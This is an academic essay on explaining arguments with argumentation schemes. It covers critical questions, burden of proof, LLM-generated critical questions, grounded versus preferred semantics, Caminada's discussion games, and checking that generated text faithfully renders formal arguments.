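The facts about Mary are the same in every row, so only the default explains the different verdicts. A text should therefore show the default, as in "The program accepts Mary's statement because nobody has given evidence that she is unreliable" or "The program does not accept Mary's statement because it has no evidence that she is reliable."

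For argument from expert opinion, Gordon and colleagues treat the expert's credibility and backup evidence as assumptions, because experts are generally credible in their own field and usually base their testimony on evidence. They treat unreliability and disagreement with other experts as exceptions, because it is easier to find one instance of unreliable behaviour than to prove there has never been any. This reflects the principle that the side with better access to the evidence should have to produce it.

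That principle could give a different answer for Mary. A patient who reads Mary's opinion in a hospital leaflet can't look up her record, but the hospital can. It would be fairer to treat her reliability as an assumption, which the hospital must support if a patient asks. Gordon and colleagues allow for this, since they regard the choice as a policy matter that varies by field.

The proof standard also affects whether a critic can establish an exception. Suppose a critic shows that Mary once falsified a medical report, and a colleague vouches for her. Under the weakest standard, *scintilla of evidence*, one argument whose premises all hold is enough to establish that she is unreliable, so the program no longer accepts her testimony. Under the *best argument* standard, the critic's argument must also outrank the colleague's. If neither outranks the other, the critic has not established the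 exception, and the program still accepts Mary's testimony.

### Who has to supply the evidence

Gordon and colleagues distinguish two duties that "burden of proof" can refer to. The *burden of production* is the duty to present some evidence. The *burden of persuasion* determines who loses if the evidence fails to convince.

They illustrate the difference with a Californian murder trial. The prosecution argues that the defendant killed with malice, which the law defines as murder. Self-defence is an exception, so the prosecution doesn't have to rule it out in advance. The defence calls a witness who testifies that the victim attacked the defendant with a knife. This meets the burden of production, and the program stops accepting the murder charge. The prosecution then calls a witness who says the defendant had time to run away.

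If the two testimonies are equally strong, the result depends on the kind of case. In a criminal trial the prosecution has the burden of persuasion, so the claim of self-defence stands. In a civil case about the same killing, the defendant would have that burden and the claim would fail. A reader who is told that the evidence on self-defence is evenly balanced therefore also needs to know which side loses a tie.

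The wording of a question can also change who must provide evidence. In *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes*, Walton and Godden (2005) examined an idea from earlier work on expert opinion, that a questioner needs evidence for a question that makes an allegation but not for one about an implicit assumption. They applied this test to practical reasoning, the scheme that argues from a goal to an action needed to achieve it, and found no clear-cut result.

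One of that scheme's questions is whether there are other means of achieving the goal. If someone asks this only to learn more, the speaker can reply, "Those are all the options I can think of. Can you think of any others?" This reply restores the argument and leaves the questioner to find an alternative. But a questioner who asks rhetorically, implying that there is another way, has made a claim and should be ready to defend it.

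A program that fixes the burden of proof in advance for each question on a list has difficulty accounting for how a question is asked. "Is Mary reliable?" and "Isn't Mary the doctor who falsified a report?" both concern reliability, but only the second contains an allegation. Recording both as `reliable(mary)` loses this difference. Keeping the original wording, and any evidence that came with it, would preserve it.

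Walton and Godden add that speakers don't have to prove their answers satisfactory, because it is up to the questioner to show that an answer is inadequate. A weak reply such as "As far as I know, she is" can therefore close a question if nobody challenges it, so a text should print the answer and not just report that there was one.

Whether anyone has a duty to ask critical questions depends on the setting. Walton and Godden observe that in court one side can let an opposing argument pass without committing itself to the conclusion, since the jury will draw its own. By contrast, Gordon and colleagues cite Dutch civil procedure, under which a court must accept factual claims that the other party does not question. A claimant who says there was a contract must first give evidence of an offer and an acceptance, but if the defendant then says nothing, the claim succeeds.

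A program that writes a report often has no opponent. If it treats unreliability as an exception, it will accept every expert nobody has complained about, including those nobody has investigated. The text should therefore report whether anyone has looked for evidence against the expert, and where.

Some accounts, such as Becker's in *Some Critical Questions about Critical Questions*, treat critical questions as possible counterarguments. Wyner, in *Questions, Arguments, and Natural Language Semantics*, calls it a category mistake to say that a question attacks an argument. On his analysis, the meaning of "Is Mary reliable?" is a division of the ways the world could be into those in which she is reliable and those in which she isn't, and an answer selects one side. An attack requires a contradiction, and only a statement can contradict something, so "No, she isn't" can attack the argument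 but the question can't.

Wyner's point doesn't rule out a question having a practical effect. Carneades accepts an assumption without support until someone questions it. The question adds no argument against the assumption, but the assumption then needs support. The text should say, "The program no longer accepts this argument, because someone has asked whether Mary is a credible expert and nobody has answered." It should not say that someone has refuted the argument.

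### Labels a reader can use

A program can show the state of each question with a short label. The following example uses the argument that a patient should have a tooth out to stop the pain. The questions are typical for practical reasoning, and the labels are illustrative, not a published standard.

| Critical question | What is on record | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Is the action feasible? | The dentist can take the tooth out on Tuesday. | Answered, in favour |
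| Is there an alternative? | No. The tooth has split down to the root and is beyond repair. | Answered, in favour |
| If there is an alternative, which works best? | There are no alternatives to compare. | Inapplicable |
| Will the action achieve the goal? | The dentist says it will stop the pain. A second dentist thinks the pain comes from the jaw joint. | Disputed |
| Are there side effects? | Nothing | Open |
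| Does the action conflict with other goals? | Nothing | Open |

The words "in favour" are necessary because the answer that helps the argument varies by question. Here it is "yes" for feasibility and "no" for alternatives. Lists written for people usually include both kinds of question, so a label such as "answered: yes" would force readers to work out whether the answer helps the argument. The Panisson model avoids this problem by storing each question as a statement that must be true for the argument to work.

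The label "inapplicable" needs the most care because it removes a question from view. In the table, it marks a follow-up question whose condition is false. The question about side effects applies, and the lack of information about them is a reason to mark it open. A program that marks a question inapplicable should print its reason, so that a reader who knows of another treatment can object.

An open question is more useful to a reader when it comes with a way to answer it. *TRACE*, the proposal for auditing the reasoning of AI agents, similarly requires any decision to defer judgment to specify the missing evidence. In the tooth example, the program could write: "Nobody has addressed side effects. Ask the dentist whether the neighbouring teeth will move."

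Readers may also want to know where an answer came from. TRACE distinguishes the parts of an argument that the source stated, those the source supplied when asked, and those the evaluator reconstructed. It counts only the source's additions as improvements to the argument. The same distinction would work well for answers to critical questions. For example, a language model's answer that the neighbouring teeth won't move may be a plausible guess, but the dentist hasn't said it.

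### The coverage ratio

TRACE summarises the state of the questions in a single number:

> coverage = answered questions ÷ applicable questions

In the tooth example, five of the six questions apply. Two have undisputed answers, so coverage is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. If the disputed question counts as answered, coverage rises to 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. The formula has no separate term for disputes, so anyone who reports the ratio should say whether they counted disputed questions as answered.

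TRACE then multiplies coverage by a score for how well the program identifies argument schemes, measured against human labels. The result is called scheme fit. For example, a score of 0.9 and coverage of 0.4 give a scheme fit of 0.36. Multiplying makes sense because good answers to the questions for the wrong scheme are of little use. But scheme fit isn't one of TRACE's hard gates, the tests that can block acceptance whatever the other scores are, so an argument with many open questions could still pass.

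The ratio also does not show whether the answers are favourable. For example, if a program found answers to all six questions about Dr Bradshaw's expert opinion on nuclear fusion, coverage would be 6 ÷ 6 = 1. But one of those answers is that fusion lies outside his field, since he is a physician, and that is enough to ruin the argument.

The ratio also doesn't reflect how important each question is. Whether taking the tooth out will stop the pain matters more than whether the dentist is free on Tuesday, but each counts as one question. The program could also easily inflate the ratio by marking the two open questions about the tooth as inapplicable, which would raise coverage from 0.4 to 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67, without answering either question.

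A less obvious problem is that TRACE's rule against penalising the same fault twice can raise an argument's coverage even when the arguer has ignored a critical question. In TRACE's worked example, the argument is that schools should fund music programmes to raise maths scores, because students who take music lessons do better in maths. One critical question is whether a third factor, such as family income, could explain both. TRACE has a formal test for causal claims that covers this question. When such a test exists, TRACE marks the question as answered by the test and records any failure under a different measure. The argument's coverage can therefore be above zero, although the arguer answers none of the critical questions.

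TRACE warns that its gates check whether the fields of a record are consistent, not whether they are true, so a program that invented its answers could still score well. The paper presents a design with worked illustrations but no performance results, so it does not show whether coverage predicts anything a reader would care about.

The ratio may be useful for comparing thousands of records. For a single argument, a few sentences are better:

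> Two of the five applicable questions have answers, both in favour. The dentists disagree about whether taking the tooth out will stop the pain. Nobody has addressed side effects or the patient's other goals.

### Filling templates and asking language models

One way to obtain critical questions is to fill in the templates that come with each argument scheme. Argument from cause to effect, for example, has slots for two events, and one of its questions is how strong the generalisation connecting them is. In a debate before the 2016 American election, Donald Trump connected people "pouring into our country" with the loss of American jobs. Filling the slots with these events gives the question "How strong is the generalisation that if people pour into the USA ..."

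The other way is to give a language model the text and ask it for critical questions. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024), in *Critical Questions Generation*, introduced this as a task for language models and compared the two methods. They reasoned that models are risky sources of counterarguments because they often lack up-to-date facts or invent them, but that a model can expose a weakness in an argument by asking a question without knowing the answer.

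The researchers used 21 passages from the 2016 election debates and *The Moral Maze*, in which earlier researchers had labelled 60 arguments with schemes. Two annotators filled the slots by hand. They dropped nine arguments because they couldn't see how the statements fitted the scheme. The quality of template questions therefore depends on the choice of scheme. The remaining 51 arguments produced 129 questions, about six per passage. About 39% of the questions needed corrections, mostly to their grammar, and the researchers discarded ten more as meaningless.

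For the other method, they gave the passages to two open models, Llama-2-13B and Zephyr-13B, and checked the results in stages:

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the two models | 495 |
| Relevant to the passage | 308 |
| Also connected to one of the labelled arguments | 191 |
| Also able to weaken that argument | 137 |

At the first check, the researchers removed questions that introduced new topics, challenged claims the speaker hadn't made, or were general enough to fit any argument, such as "What assumptions is the argument making?" Adding a definition of critical questions to the prompt lowered the share of relevant questions from 81% to 71% for Llama-2 and from 68% to 29% for Zephyr, largely because both models produced more of these general questions.

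The final check was whether an answer to the question could make the argument less acceptable. Two annotators who tried it reached an agreement of 0.65, so the check leaves room for disagreement. The final figure, 28% of the candidates, may also be too low, because the researchers could not validate the 117 relevant questions that matched no labelled argument, and some of those may have been good.

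Both models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, so these failure rates are a poor guide to what a model would produce today. The models' questions and the template questions overlapped little. Because one model question can apply to several arguments, the 137 valid questions formed 207 question-argument pairs. The scheme's own list contained an equivalent question for only 52 of these pairs, or 25%. Those 52 pairs can cover at most 52 of the 129 template questions, so the models missed at least 77.

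The two methods also favoured different subjects:

| What the question concerns | Template questions | Valid model questions |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 24.0% | 26.6% |
| Link between premises and conclusion | 27.1% | 20.8% |
| Consequences | 10.9% | 16.9% |
| Definitions | 0% | 16.4% |
| Exceptions | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| Sources | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Alternatives | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| Other | 4.7% | 9.7% |

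The models generated questions about what terms meant, which no template did. In one *Moral Maze* passage, a speaker argued that money had not flowed into industry because a certain form of capitalism wasn't generating "sufficient surpluses". The templates led to questions about the strength of that generalisation and about other possible causes. One model generated a question about how to define and measure "sufficient surpluses", which is a good question because the argument can't be tested without an answer.

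But the models seldom asked about exceptions or sources. Whether Mary is reliable is a question about a source, and under the Carneades treatment it can change the verdict only if someone raises it. A program that relied on these models alone would often miss such an exception and accept the argument by default. Calvo Figueras and Agerri recommend using both methods to build reference data, and this also seems sound for a program that explains arguments.

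In 2025 the task became a public competition at the 12th Workshop on Argument Mining. Entrants had to produce three critical questions for each passage, and the scoring rewarded useful ones. The winning team, from the research institute ELLIS Alicante, used one language model to write many candidate questions and another to select the best. This approach makes sense given the earlier results, in which models produced some good questions but more poor ones. The limit of three also keeps the output short. However, a useful question may not be one of the three most important, and readers can't see which questions the selecting model rejected.

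### Why a list is never complete

The 155 valid pairs that had no equivalent in the schemes' lists show that those lists leave out reasonable questions. This fits Walton and Godden's statement that critical questions are only part of assessing an argument. Even when every question has a satisfactory answer, some other consideration may count against the conclusion.

Because the arguments are defeasible, Walton and Godden hold that an evaluation can be complete only relative to a particular body of information. They use the burden of proof to determine when questioning ends. If the speaker can't answer a question satisfactorily, the argument fails and questioning can stop. If the speaker has answered and the questioner can't show what is wrong with the answer, the argument stands for now. A text should therefore avoid "All critical questions have been answered, so the argument is sound." It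 could instead report that the six standard questions for expert opinion have been answered, based on the records available on a given date.

To make the list of critical questions complete, Wyner instead proposes making every premise of a scheme explicit, including those now hidden in the questions. A program could then generate yes-or-no questions by asking whether each premise is true. The list would cover every stated premise, but somebody would still have to decide which premises belong to the scheme, and any they overlooked would be missing from the questions too.

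His proposal responds to a broader complaint that a bare list of critical questions doesn't explain why those questions belong to the scheme, how each one relates to the argument, or why a question from one scheme can't be used against an unrelated argument. Explicit premises make the connection visible. If "Mary is reliable" is among the premises, readers can see what a bad answer would contradict. But adding premises makes the argument longer, which is why Walton and Reed preferred to keep the questions separate.

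A program can keep the short scheme and still explain its questions. Gordon and colleagues describe four roles that Bart Verheij identified for critical questions. A question may challenge a premise, point to an exceptional situation, set a condition for using the scheme, or point to other arguments against the conclusion. Godden and Walton (2007) base the questions on three general criteria, that the premises be relevant, acceptable and sufficient. A program could use either account to add a reason to each question. For example, "Is Mary reliable?" could become "Is Mary reliable? Her job is a reason to believe her only if she reports honestly what she knows."

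### Which questions to show

Explanations make each entry longer, and there may already be too many entries. Wyner mentions a version of practical reasoning, extended to include values, that has sixteen critical questions. Six questions for each of the four arguments in the debt debate would make twenty-four, several times the length of the arguments. A reader may well skip such a list and miss the one question that matters. Experiments with readers would be needed to show whether shorter lists improve people's judgments.

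To shorten the list, the program can assume the worst answer to each question in turn and recalculate the acceptance statuses. It then gives priority to the questions whose worst answer would change a conclusion the reader cares about.

Suppose a reader of the debt debate wants to know whether to accept argument c, Fox's warning that writing off debt might not help ordinary people. Argument d attacks c, and b and d attack each other. One critical question for argument a is whether South Korea encouraged saving. If it didn't, a fails, but b, c and d keep their statuses, because b uses T4 as a premise independently of a.

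The question of whether the people under discussion are an exception to the rule of disciplined saving is different, because its answer could decide whether the program accepts Fox's warning. If they are an exception, argument b fails. Nothing then attacks d, so the program accepts d and rejects c. Neither speaker answered this question.

This method measures importance only within the graph. A reader might reasonably trust T4 less after learning that its one example was false, even though no status had changed. The program also can't test questions that nobody has put into a form it can evaluate, such as what Fox meant by "help". It should therefore keep the full list available and present the short one as a selection:

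> Neither speaker said whether the people who most need relief are an exception to the rule that people should save. The answer could change the verdict on Fox's argument. Other open questions are available on request.

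## Explaining why an argument is accepted or rejected

An open question could change the verdict on Fox's argument, so a reader will want to know the current verdict and how the program reached it. Fox warns that writing off debt might not help ordinary people, which is argument c of the debt debate. The only objection to c is Dearden's argument d, and arguments b and d are objections to each other. Argument c is undecided by one common standard and defensible by another, and neither result is a mistake.

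Listing the premises and rules behind c would not explain either result, because d is not among them. In *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) describe a similar fault in early expert systems, which explained a decision by showing the rules that led to it but not the system's goals and strategy. They argue that working with symbols is hardly enough to make a modern reasoning system explainable.

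### Grounded and preferred semantics

In formal argumentation, a semantics is a standard for deciding which arguments to accept, based on which arguments attack which. Under **grounded semantics**, the program first accepts the arguments that nothing attacks. It then adds any argument whose attackers are all attacked by accepted arguments, and repeats this step until there is nothing more to add. Under **preferred semantics**, it looks for positions that a reasonable person could hold. Each is a set of arguments that don't attack one another and that answer every attack on them, and it isn't part of any larger set that does the same.

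Formally, let *S* be a set of arguments from the graph:

- *S* is *conflict-free* if no argument in *S* attacks an argument in *S*.
- *S* *defends* an argument *x* if, for every argument *y* that attacks *x*, some argument in *S* attacks *y*.
- *S* is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- *S* is *preferred* if it is admissible and no larger admissible set contains it.
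- *S* is *complete* if it is conflict-free and contains exactly the arguments that it defends.
- The *grounded* set is the smallest complete set.

To find the grounded set of a finite graph, write *F*(*S*) for the arguments that *S* defends. The program starts with the empty set and applies *F* until the result stops changing. The attacks in the debt debate are b ⇄ d → c, with a standing apart, so the calculation is short:

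> *F*(∅) = {a}, and *F*({a}) = {a}

The grounded set is {a}. The empty set defends a because nothing attacks it. Accepting a does not help to defend b, c or d, since a attacks no other argument.

The preferred sets are {a, b, c} and {a, d}. Someone who accepts c must also accept b, because d attacks c and only b attacks d. Arguments b and c don't conflict. Someone who accepts d needs no other argument to defend it, because d attacks b in return. Argument a can be accepted along with b and c, or along with d. Neither set can grow, because d conflicts with both b and c. Cerutti and colleagues report the same two sets.

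| Argument | Grounded semantics | First preferred set, {a, b, c} | Second preferred set, {a, d} |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| b | Undecided | Accepted | Rejected |
| c | Undecided | Accepted | Rejected |
| d | Undecided | Rejected | Accepted |

Researchers call an argument *credulously accepted* if it belongs to at least one preferred set and *sceptically accepted* if it belongs to all of them. All four arguments here are credulously accepted, but only *a* is sceptically accepted.

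In this example the sceptical test and grounded semantics pick out the same argument, but they can lead to different conclusions. In the CISpaces analysis of Squirrel City, every preferred set contained an argument that the tunnel route was blocked, but no single argument for this was in all of them. The grounded set is part of every preferred set, so it could contain none of these arguments. A program using grounded semantics would therefore not have accepted that the route was blocked, which is too cautious for someone planning an evacuation.

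### The grounded discussion game

These calculations make poor explanations. In *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion*, Caminada imagines a doctor who asks why a program recommends a treatment and is told that the argument for it is "in the minimal fixpoint of monotonic function F". This describes the grounded set accurately but is useless to the doctor. Caminada instead proposes a discussion with fixed rules, in which a proponent defends an argument and an opponent raises doubts.

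Caminada, in *A Discussion Game for Grounded Semantics*, gives the players four moves:

| Move | Player | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| HTB(*x*) | Proponent | *x* has to be the case. |
| CB(*x*) | Opponent | *x* can be the case, or at least nobody can rule it out. |
| CONCEDE(*x*) | Opponent | I agree that *x* has to be the case. |
| RETRACT(*x*) | Opponent | I no longer hold that *x* can be the case. |

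The proponent opens with an HTB move for the argument under discussion. Each CB move by the opponent must attack the proponent's most recent unconceded argument, and each later HTB move by the proponent must attack the argument the opponent has just raised. The opponent must concede an argument after retracting every attack on it, and must retract an argument after conceding one that attacks it. The proponent wins if the opponent concedes the opening argument.

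The proponent also has the burden of proof, which includes keeping the discussion from going in circles. If HTB and CB moves use the same argument twice, the discussion ends and the proponent loses.

For argument c the game goes like this:

> HTB(c), CB(d), HTB(b), CB(d)

The proponent asserts that Fox's warning has to be the case. The opponent replies with d, that the debts already written off count against the need for discipline. The proponent answers with b, that the economy's need for incentives shows that people do need discipline. But d also attacks b, so the opponent raises d again. This repetition ends the game without the opponent having conceded anything.

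A proponent who plays badly can lose a game even when the argument being defended is in the grounded set. Here the proponent had no choice of move, because b is the only argument that attacks d, so the loss shows that the defended argument is outside the set.

The result would change if someone added a new argument e, with evidence that the massive write-offs in T6 never took place, and nothing attacked e. The proponent could then win:

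> HTB(c), CB(d), HTB(e), CONCEDE(e), RETRACT(d), CONCEDE(c)

The proponent could still lose the game by answering d with b, as before. Caminada's strategy avoids this by preferring the reply that needs the fewest rounds of defence. Argument e needs none, whereas b needs another argument to defeat d first. *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (2025) uses a similar ranking to build its dialogues, so that each exchange moves closer to an argument that nothing attacks. The strategy also suits programs that write explanations, because a reply that doesn't depend on the disputed point is more useful to a reader.

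### Showing that an argument is defensible

Preferred semantics requires a different discussion, because the proponent only has to show that someone *can* reasonably accept c. Caminada compares this discussion to Socratic questioning, in which one person takes a position and another tries to lead them into a contradiction. The questioner may ask how the position deals with any argument that attacks it, but may not ask the same question twice.

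Write in(*x*) for "my position accepts *x*" and out(*x*) for "then your position must reject *x*; on what grounds?" The discussion of c takes three moves:

> in(c), out(d), in(b)

Only d attacks b, and the questioner has already asked about d, so the questioner has no questions left and loses. The defender has built the admissible position {b, c}, and adding a turns it into the first preferred set.

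Cerutti and colleagues show the same reasoning as a *dispute tree*. *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory* (2019) describes each branch of such a tree as a sequence of attacking arguments that the proponent and opponent put forward in turn. The tree for c has a single branch, with c at the root, d below it and b below d.

Both discussions therefore use the same three arguments, but returning to d has a different effect in each. In the grounded game, it defeats the proponent, who has failed to overcome the objection. In the Socratic game, it is pointless because the defender has already given an answer consistent with the rest of the position.

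The defender can also easily win the Socratic game for d, with the moves in(d), out(b), in(d). The defender may repeat an argument, so d can serve as its own defence. A win for c is therefore no evidence against d, and a text that reports only one of these wins is misleading.

### Stating the standard in the text

A program could turn the result of the grounded game into this text:

> The program leaves Fox's argument undecided. She assumes that people need the discipline to save, but the debts already written off are a reason to doubt this. The economy's need for incentives is a reason to believe it, but the written-off debts count against that reason too. The program accepts an argument only if every objection to it has an answer that doesn't rely on a point still in dispute.

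The result of the Socratic game would read differently:

> Fox's argument is defensible. The debts already written off are a reason to doubt that people need the discipline to save. But someone can consistently accept her argument if they think the economy's need for incentives shows that people do need that discipline. The opposite view is also defensible. The program calls an argument defensible if it belongs to at least one consistent position that answers every objection to it.

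The last sentence of each text helps reconcile the two, but a designer trying to be brief would probably cut it. If the first program printed only "not accepted" and the second only "accepted", a reader who saw both would conclude that one program had made an error. A reader who saw only the second would probably take "accepted" to mean that Fox had won the argument.

The first text uses "undecided" instead of "rejected" because, under grounded semantics, a program rejects an argument only if it accepts something that attacks that argument. The program would reject c if the people under discussion proved to be an exception to the rule of disciplined saving. The explanation would then have to trace the exception's effect through b and d. It should also distinguish rejecting the argument from rejecting its conclusion, since debt relief might fail to help ordinary people for some reason that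 Fox never mentioned.

The choice of standard depends on what the reader is going to do. A doctor about to prescribe a drug has good reason to want grounded semantics. An analyst comparing explanations of a riot needs to see the rival positions, and grounded semantics would label most of them "undecided".

### Presenting two defensible positions

A program can organise its text around the disagreement that separates rival positions, instead of listing the positions one after another as the CISpaces report does. For the debt debate, Cerutti and colleagues suggest organising the text around the disagreement between b and d. They find this disagreement using *issues*, which are groups of arguments whose acceptance statuses are tied together. Two arguments belong to the same issue if they have the same status in every complete position, or if one is accepted exactly when the other is rejected.

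They give {b, d} as an issue of this graph, but by their own definition the issue should also include c. The table above shows why: c has the same status as b in every column. The definition therefore finds arguments that stand or fall together, without showing which of them the others depend on. The direction of the attacks supplies this. Evidence against c would leave b and d as they were, because c attacks nothing, whereas evidence that settled the conflict between b and d would settle c as well. A program should name b against d as the disagreement and present c as a consequence:

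> The analysis supports two positions, which differ on whether people need the discipline to save. In the first, the economy's need for incentives shows that people need this discipline, so Fox's argument against writing off debt stands. In the second, the debts already written off show that people don't need it, and her argument loses a premise. South Korea's policies are a reason to think an economy needs incentives in both positions. The analysis favours neither position.

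The text does not use "Fox's position" or "Dearden's position" because the analysts took both b and d from Dearden's answer. It also tells the reader to look for evidence about discipline.

Naming disagreements becomes more useful as their number grows, because a graph with *k* separate ties like this one has 2^*k* preferred sets. Nobody would read the 1,024 sets that ten ties would produce, but a program could describe the ten disagreements in a page.

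### What a short explanation can leave out

An explanation of c under either standard can omit argument a, because a doesn't affect the verdict. But dispute trees cover only attacks, so the program has to select supporting arguments separately. For example, a reader who doubts that an economy needs incentives would want to know about South Korea.

The verdict determines which objections the explanation needs:

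| Verdict | What to include | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Every objection, with one successful reply to each | Further replies to the same objection |
| Rejected | One accepted objection, with whatever defends it | Other objections |
| Undecided | Every unresolved objection, and why nothing settles it | Objections that the program has rejected |

Acceptance needs the most explanation, because a single unanswered objection would overturn it. The program can still shorten the text by choosing its replies well. The Socratic game takes two moves for each objection the defender has to answer, plus one, so the position that faces the fewest objections gives the shortest discussion. Finding that position is hard for large graphs. Even checking that a given position faces the fewest objections is coNP-complete, so no fast general method is known.

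A full tree can repeat the same argument on many branches, and Caminada notes that in some cases the number of moves grows exponentially with the number of arguments involved. In the grounded game, a proponent who follows the recommended strategy needs only two moves per argument, as in the winning discussion above, which took six moves for c, d and e. A written explanation can similarly avoid repetition by answering an objection once and referring back to the answer.

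Leaving out other objections is safe if the reader only wants the verdict, but it can mislead someone who goes on to challenge the reasons. Suppose the program has rejected Fox's argument because of d, and someone has also shown that debt relief usually comes with strict budgeting rules, which contradicts her premise that it involves no discipline (T2). Either objection is enough to explain the rejection. But a reader who sees only d and finds a fault in it will expect the program to accept Fox's argument, even though the second objection still defeats it. Adding the sentence "One other objection would also defeat this argument" would prevent this.

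The same caution applies to ABDA-NL, which displays the grounded game in words. Bowers and colleagues explain that it shows only the counterarguments that matter under grounded semantics. This keeps the display small, but a reader who thinks of an omitted objection can't tell whether the program evaluated it.

### Follow-up questions

A dialogue can reduce this problem, because readers can raise the objections that concern them. In Caminada's example, a program recommends a medicine as the most effective. The doctor objects that the patient is diabetic and could suffer side effects, and the program replies that recent studies found these to be relatively minor. A doctor whose patient is not diabetic would not need to read that reply.

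Caminada wants such discussions to feel natural but also to match the semantics exactly, so that the program can win the discussion of an argument if and only if the semantics accepts that argument. Without this match, a program could talk users into conclusions that its own reasoning does not support.

*EQRbot* (Castagna, Garton and colleagues, 2023) describes a Telegram chatbot that answers patients' questions about treatment advice. The chatbot is part of CONSULT, a system that helps people manage chronic conditions. CONSULT builds arguments from health records, sensor readings and clinical guidelines, and a solver works out which are acceptable. The chatbot is named after its argument scheme, "explanation-question-response", which combines argument from expert opinion with practical reasoning and has ten critical questions. In outline, the scheme is that acting on an expert's opinion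 in the present situation will bring about a new situation that achieves a goal and promotes some value.

In their example, Frida is pregnant and has a fever and headache from COVID-19. The bot's first message recommends paracetamol and gives the source of the advice (guidelines from NICE, which advises the health service in England), the expected effect on her symptoms, and the benefit to her wellbeing. She then asks why the bot relies on NICE, why that field of medicine is relevant, and whether there are alternatives. Each answer comes from a separate argument with its own scheme. She learns only from the last answer that the bot preferred paracetamol to other drugs because it is the most appropriate choice given her pregnancy.

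Frida can phrase her questions freely, unlike users of CONSULT's earlier chatbot, who chose from fixed options. The program prompts her for a context and a specific request, removes common words, reduces the rest to their dictionary forms, and retrieves the stored explanation that matches best. It generates all its explanations before the conversation and can't change them during it. If Frida wrote that she had already taken paracetamol that morning, the program couldn't revise its advice, only look for a stored explanation with similar words. It gives a random reply to input it classifies as irrelevant, which is a poor choice for medical advice.

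Castagna and colleagues prove that the retrieval procedure gives correct answers and can deliver every answer the user requests, assuming that users ask only what the system can answer and can try again after a mismatch. The bot has trouble with questions that refer to an argument from earlier in the conversation. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2022) proposes a formal dialogue protocol that could improve how the bot handles such exchanges. The 2023 paper describes a planned two-week study with patients but has no results from users.

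If several explanations are acceptable, the bot picks one at random, on the grounds that all are equally good. This is harmless if they give different reasons for the same treatment. But if "acceptable" means belonging to at least one preferred set, two acceptable explanations could recommend different treatments. The patient would then receive one of two defensible recommendations by chance, without being told about the other.

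*Argument Schemes for Explainable Planning* (Mahesar and Parsons, 2020) uses schemes to explain plans, which are sequences of actions a program has worked out to reach a goal. Its example starts with a tower of four blocks, with A on B, B on C, and C on D. The goal is to have C on A and D on B. The plan is to move A, B and C to the table one at a time, then put C on A and D on B.

The user first asks whether the plan is possible and gets a summary argument that goes through the plan from the first state to the last. The user can then ask whether a particular action, a set of simultaneous actions, a state or a goal is possible, and each question has its own scheme. For the first action, the argument is that block A sits on B with nothing on top of it, so the program can move A to the table, as the goal requires. The published wording is much longer because it gives the position of every block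 before and after each move. A program could print only the positions that change.

Mahesar and Parsons treat each question as an attack on the plan's argument and each answer as an attack on the question. Since every question has an answer, the argument for the plan belongs to the grounded set. They conclude that it belongs there if and only if the explanation is acceptable to the user. This doesn't follow, because a user can agree that every step is possible and still object to the plan.

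A user might ask, for instance, why the program puts C on the table when it could go straight onto A. Čyras and colleagues class this as a "why not" question, one about why the system did not reach a different outcome. The program puts C on the table because it has only two kinds of action, and the one that takes a block off another always puts it on the table. None of the five critical questions would reveal this, because they are all about what is possible rather than about alternatives. If there were also a question about whether another sequence of actions would reach the goal, the program could state the restriction in its answer and the user could dispute it.

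## Checking that the text says what the formal argument says

A program can evaluate an argument correctly and still print a sentence that misstates it. The reader then accepts or disputes a different argument. The table shows five ways this can happen, using earlier examples.

| What changes | Formal argument | Misleading sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "Normally" becomes "always" | If the report predicts rain, you should normally take an umbrella. | "Whenever the report predicts rain, you must take an umbrella." |
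| A negation disappears | Argument d concludes that people do *not* need the discipline to save. | "We have written off massive debts, so people need the discipline to save." |
| An assumption reads as a fact | The program assumes that Mary is reliable. | "Mary, a reliable doctor, says that smoking causes cancer." |
| An attack on an inference reads as a denial of the conclusion | You will be indoors all day, so the forecast is no reason to take an umbrella. | "You will be indoors all day, so you should not take an umbrella." |
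| The text adds a plausible reason | Mary is a doctor, and doctors know about cancer. | "Mary has treated lung cancer for years, so she knows about cancer." |

The fourth change is the easiest to miss. The misleading sentence rules out every reason for taking an umbrella, but being indoors all day removes only one. You might have another, such as returning it to a friend.

Fluency is a poor guide to whether a text preserves the meaning of a formal argument. *FOL2NS* (2026) describes a model that writes English from formulas in first-order logic, a notation for statements with words like "all" and "some". Nearly all its sentences were grammatical and read smoothly, but fewer than half of the examples fully preserved the logical structure. In one example, the formula contained an exclusive "or" (one or the other, but not both), but the English put the two options side by side without showing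 that they excluded each other.

Negations may survive translation between human languages better than one would expect. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), language models kept them almost perfectly in most languages. The exception was Chinese, but about 90% of the apparent failures from Chinese to English used an opposite, such as "unclear" for "not clear". A program that checked a text by looking for the word "not" would raise many false alarms. Negations in formal notation may be harder to preserve because they can be stacked, as in the *Popov v. Hayashi* rule that negates "Hayashi does not have to return the ball".

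Claims can also become broader in less obvious ways than "normally" becoming "always". *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) tested ten models for three of these: dropping a quantifier, putting a past-tense result in the present tense, and turning a description into a recommendation. All three could affect Dearden's remark that South Korea, as it grew, at times used economic policy to encourage saving, which might become "Economic policy encourages saving" and then "Governments should encourage saving".

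### How ABDA-NL words its arguments

ABDA-NL, the program that models *Popov v. Hayashi*, avoids most of these errors because templates, not its language model, produce the sentences that report its arguments. It has three layers:

1. *The engine* builds the arguments and attacks and works out which arguments to accept under grounded semantics. It starts again from the current facts and rules after every change.
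2. *The rendering layer* turns the results into English with templates and a glossary.
3. *The language model* is optional, and everything except answering questions and proposing rules works without it.

The glossary gives each identifier a description in plain English and, where necessary, a separate wording for its negation. The templates supply the words that connect these descriptions, including "normally" for defeasible rules and "necessarily" for strict ones. Here is one rule from *Popov v. Hayashi* beside its sentence:

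| Formal rule | Sentence |
|---|---|
| `cs3_valid` | IF inconsistent testimony is unreliable (cs3) |
| `testimony_inconsistent` | AND Popov's testimony is inconsistent, ambiguous, and unconvincing |
| `=>` | THEN NORMALLY |
| `-wt1` | Popov's control-testimony doesn't stand on its own (wt1) |

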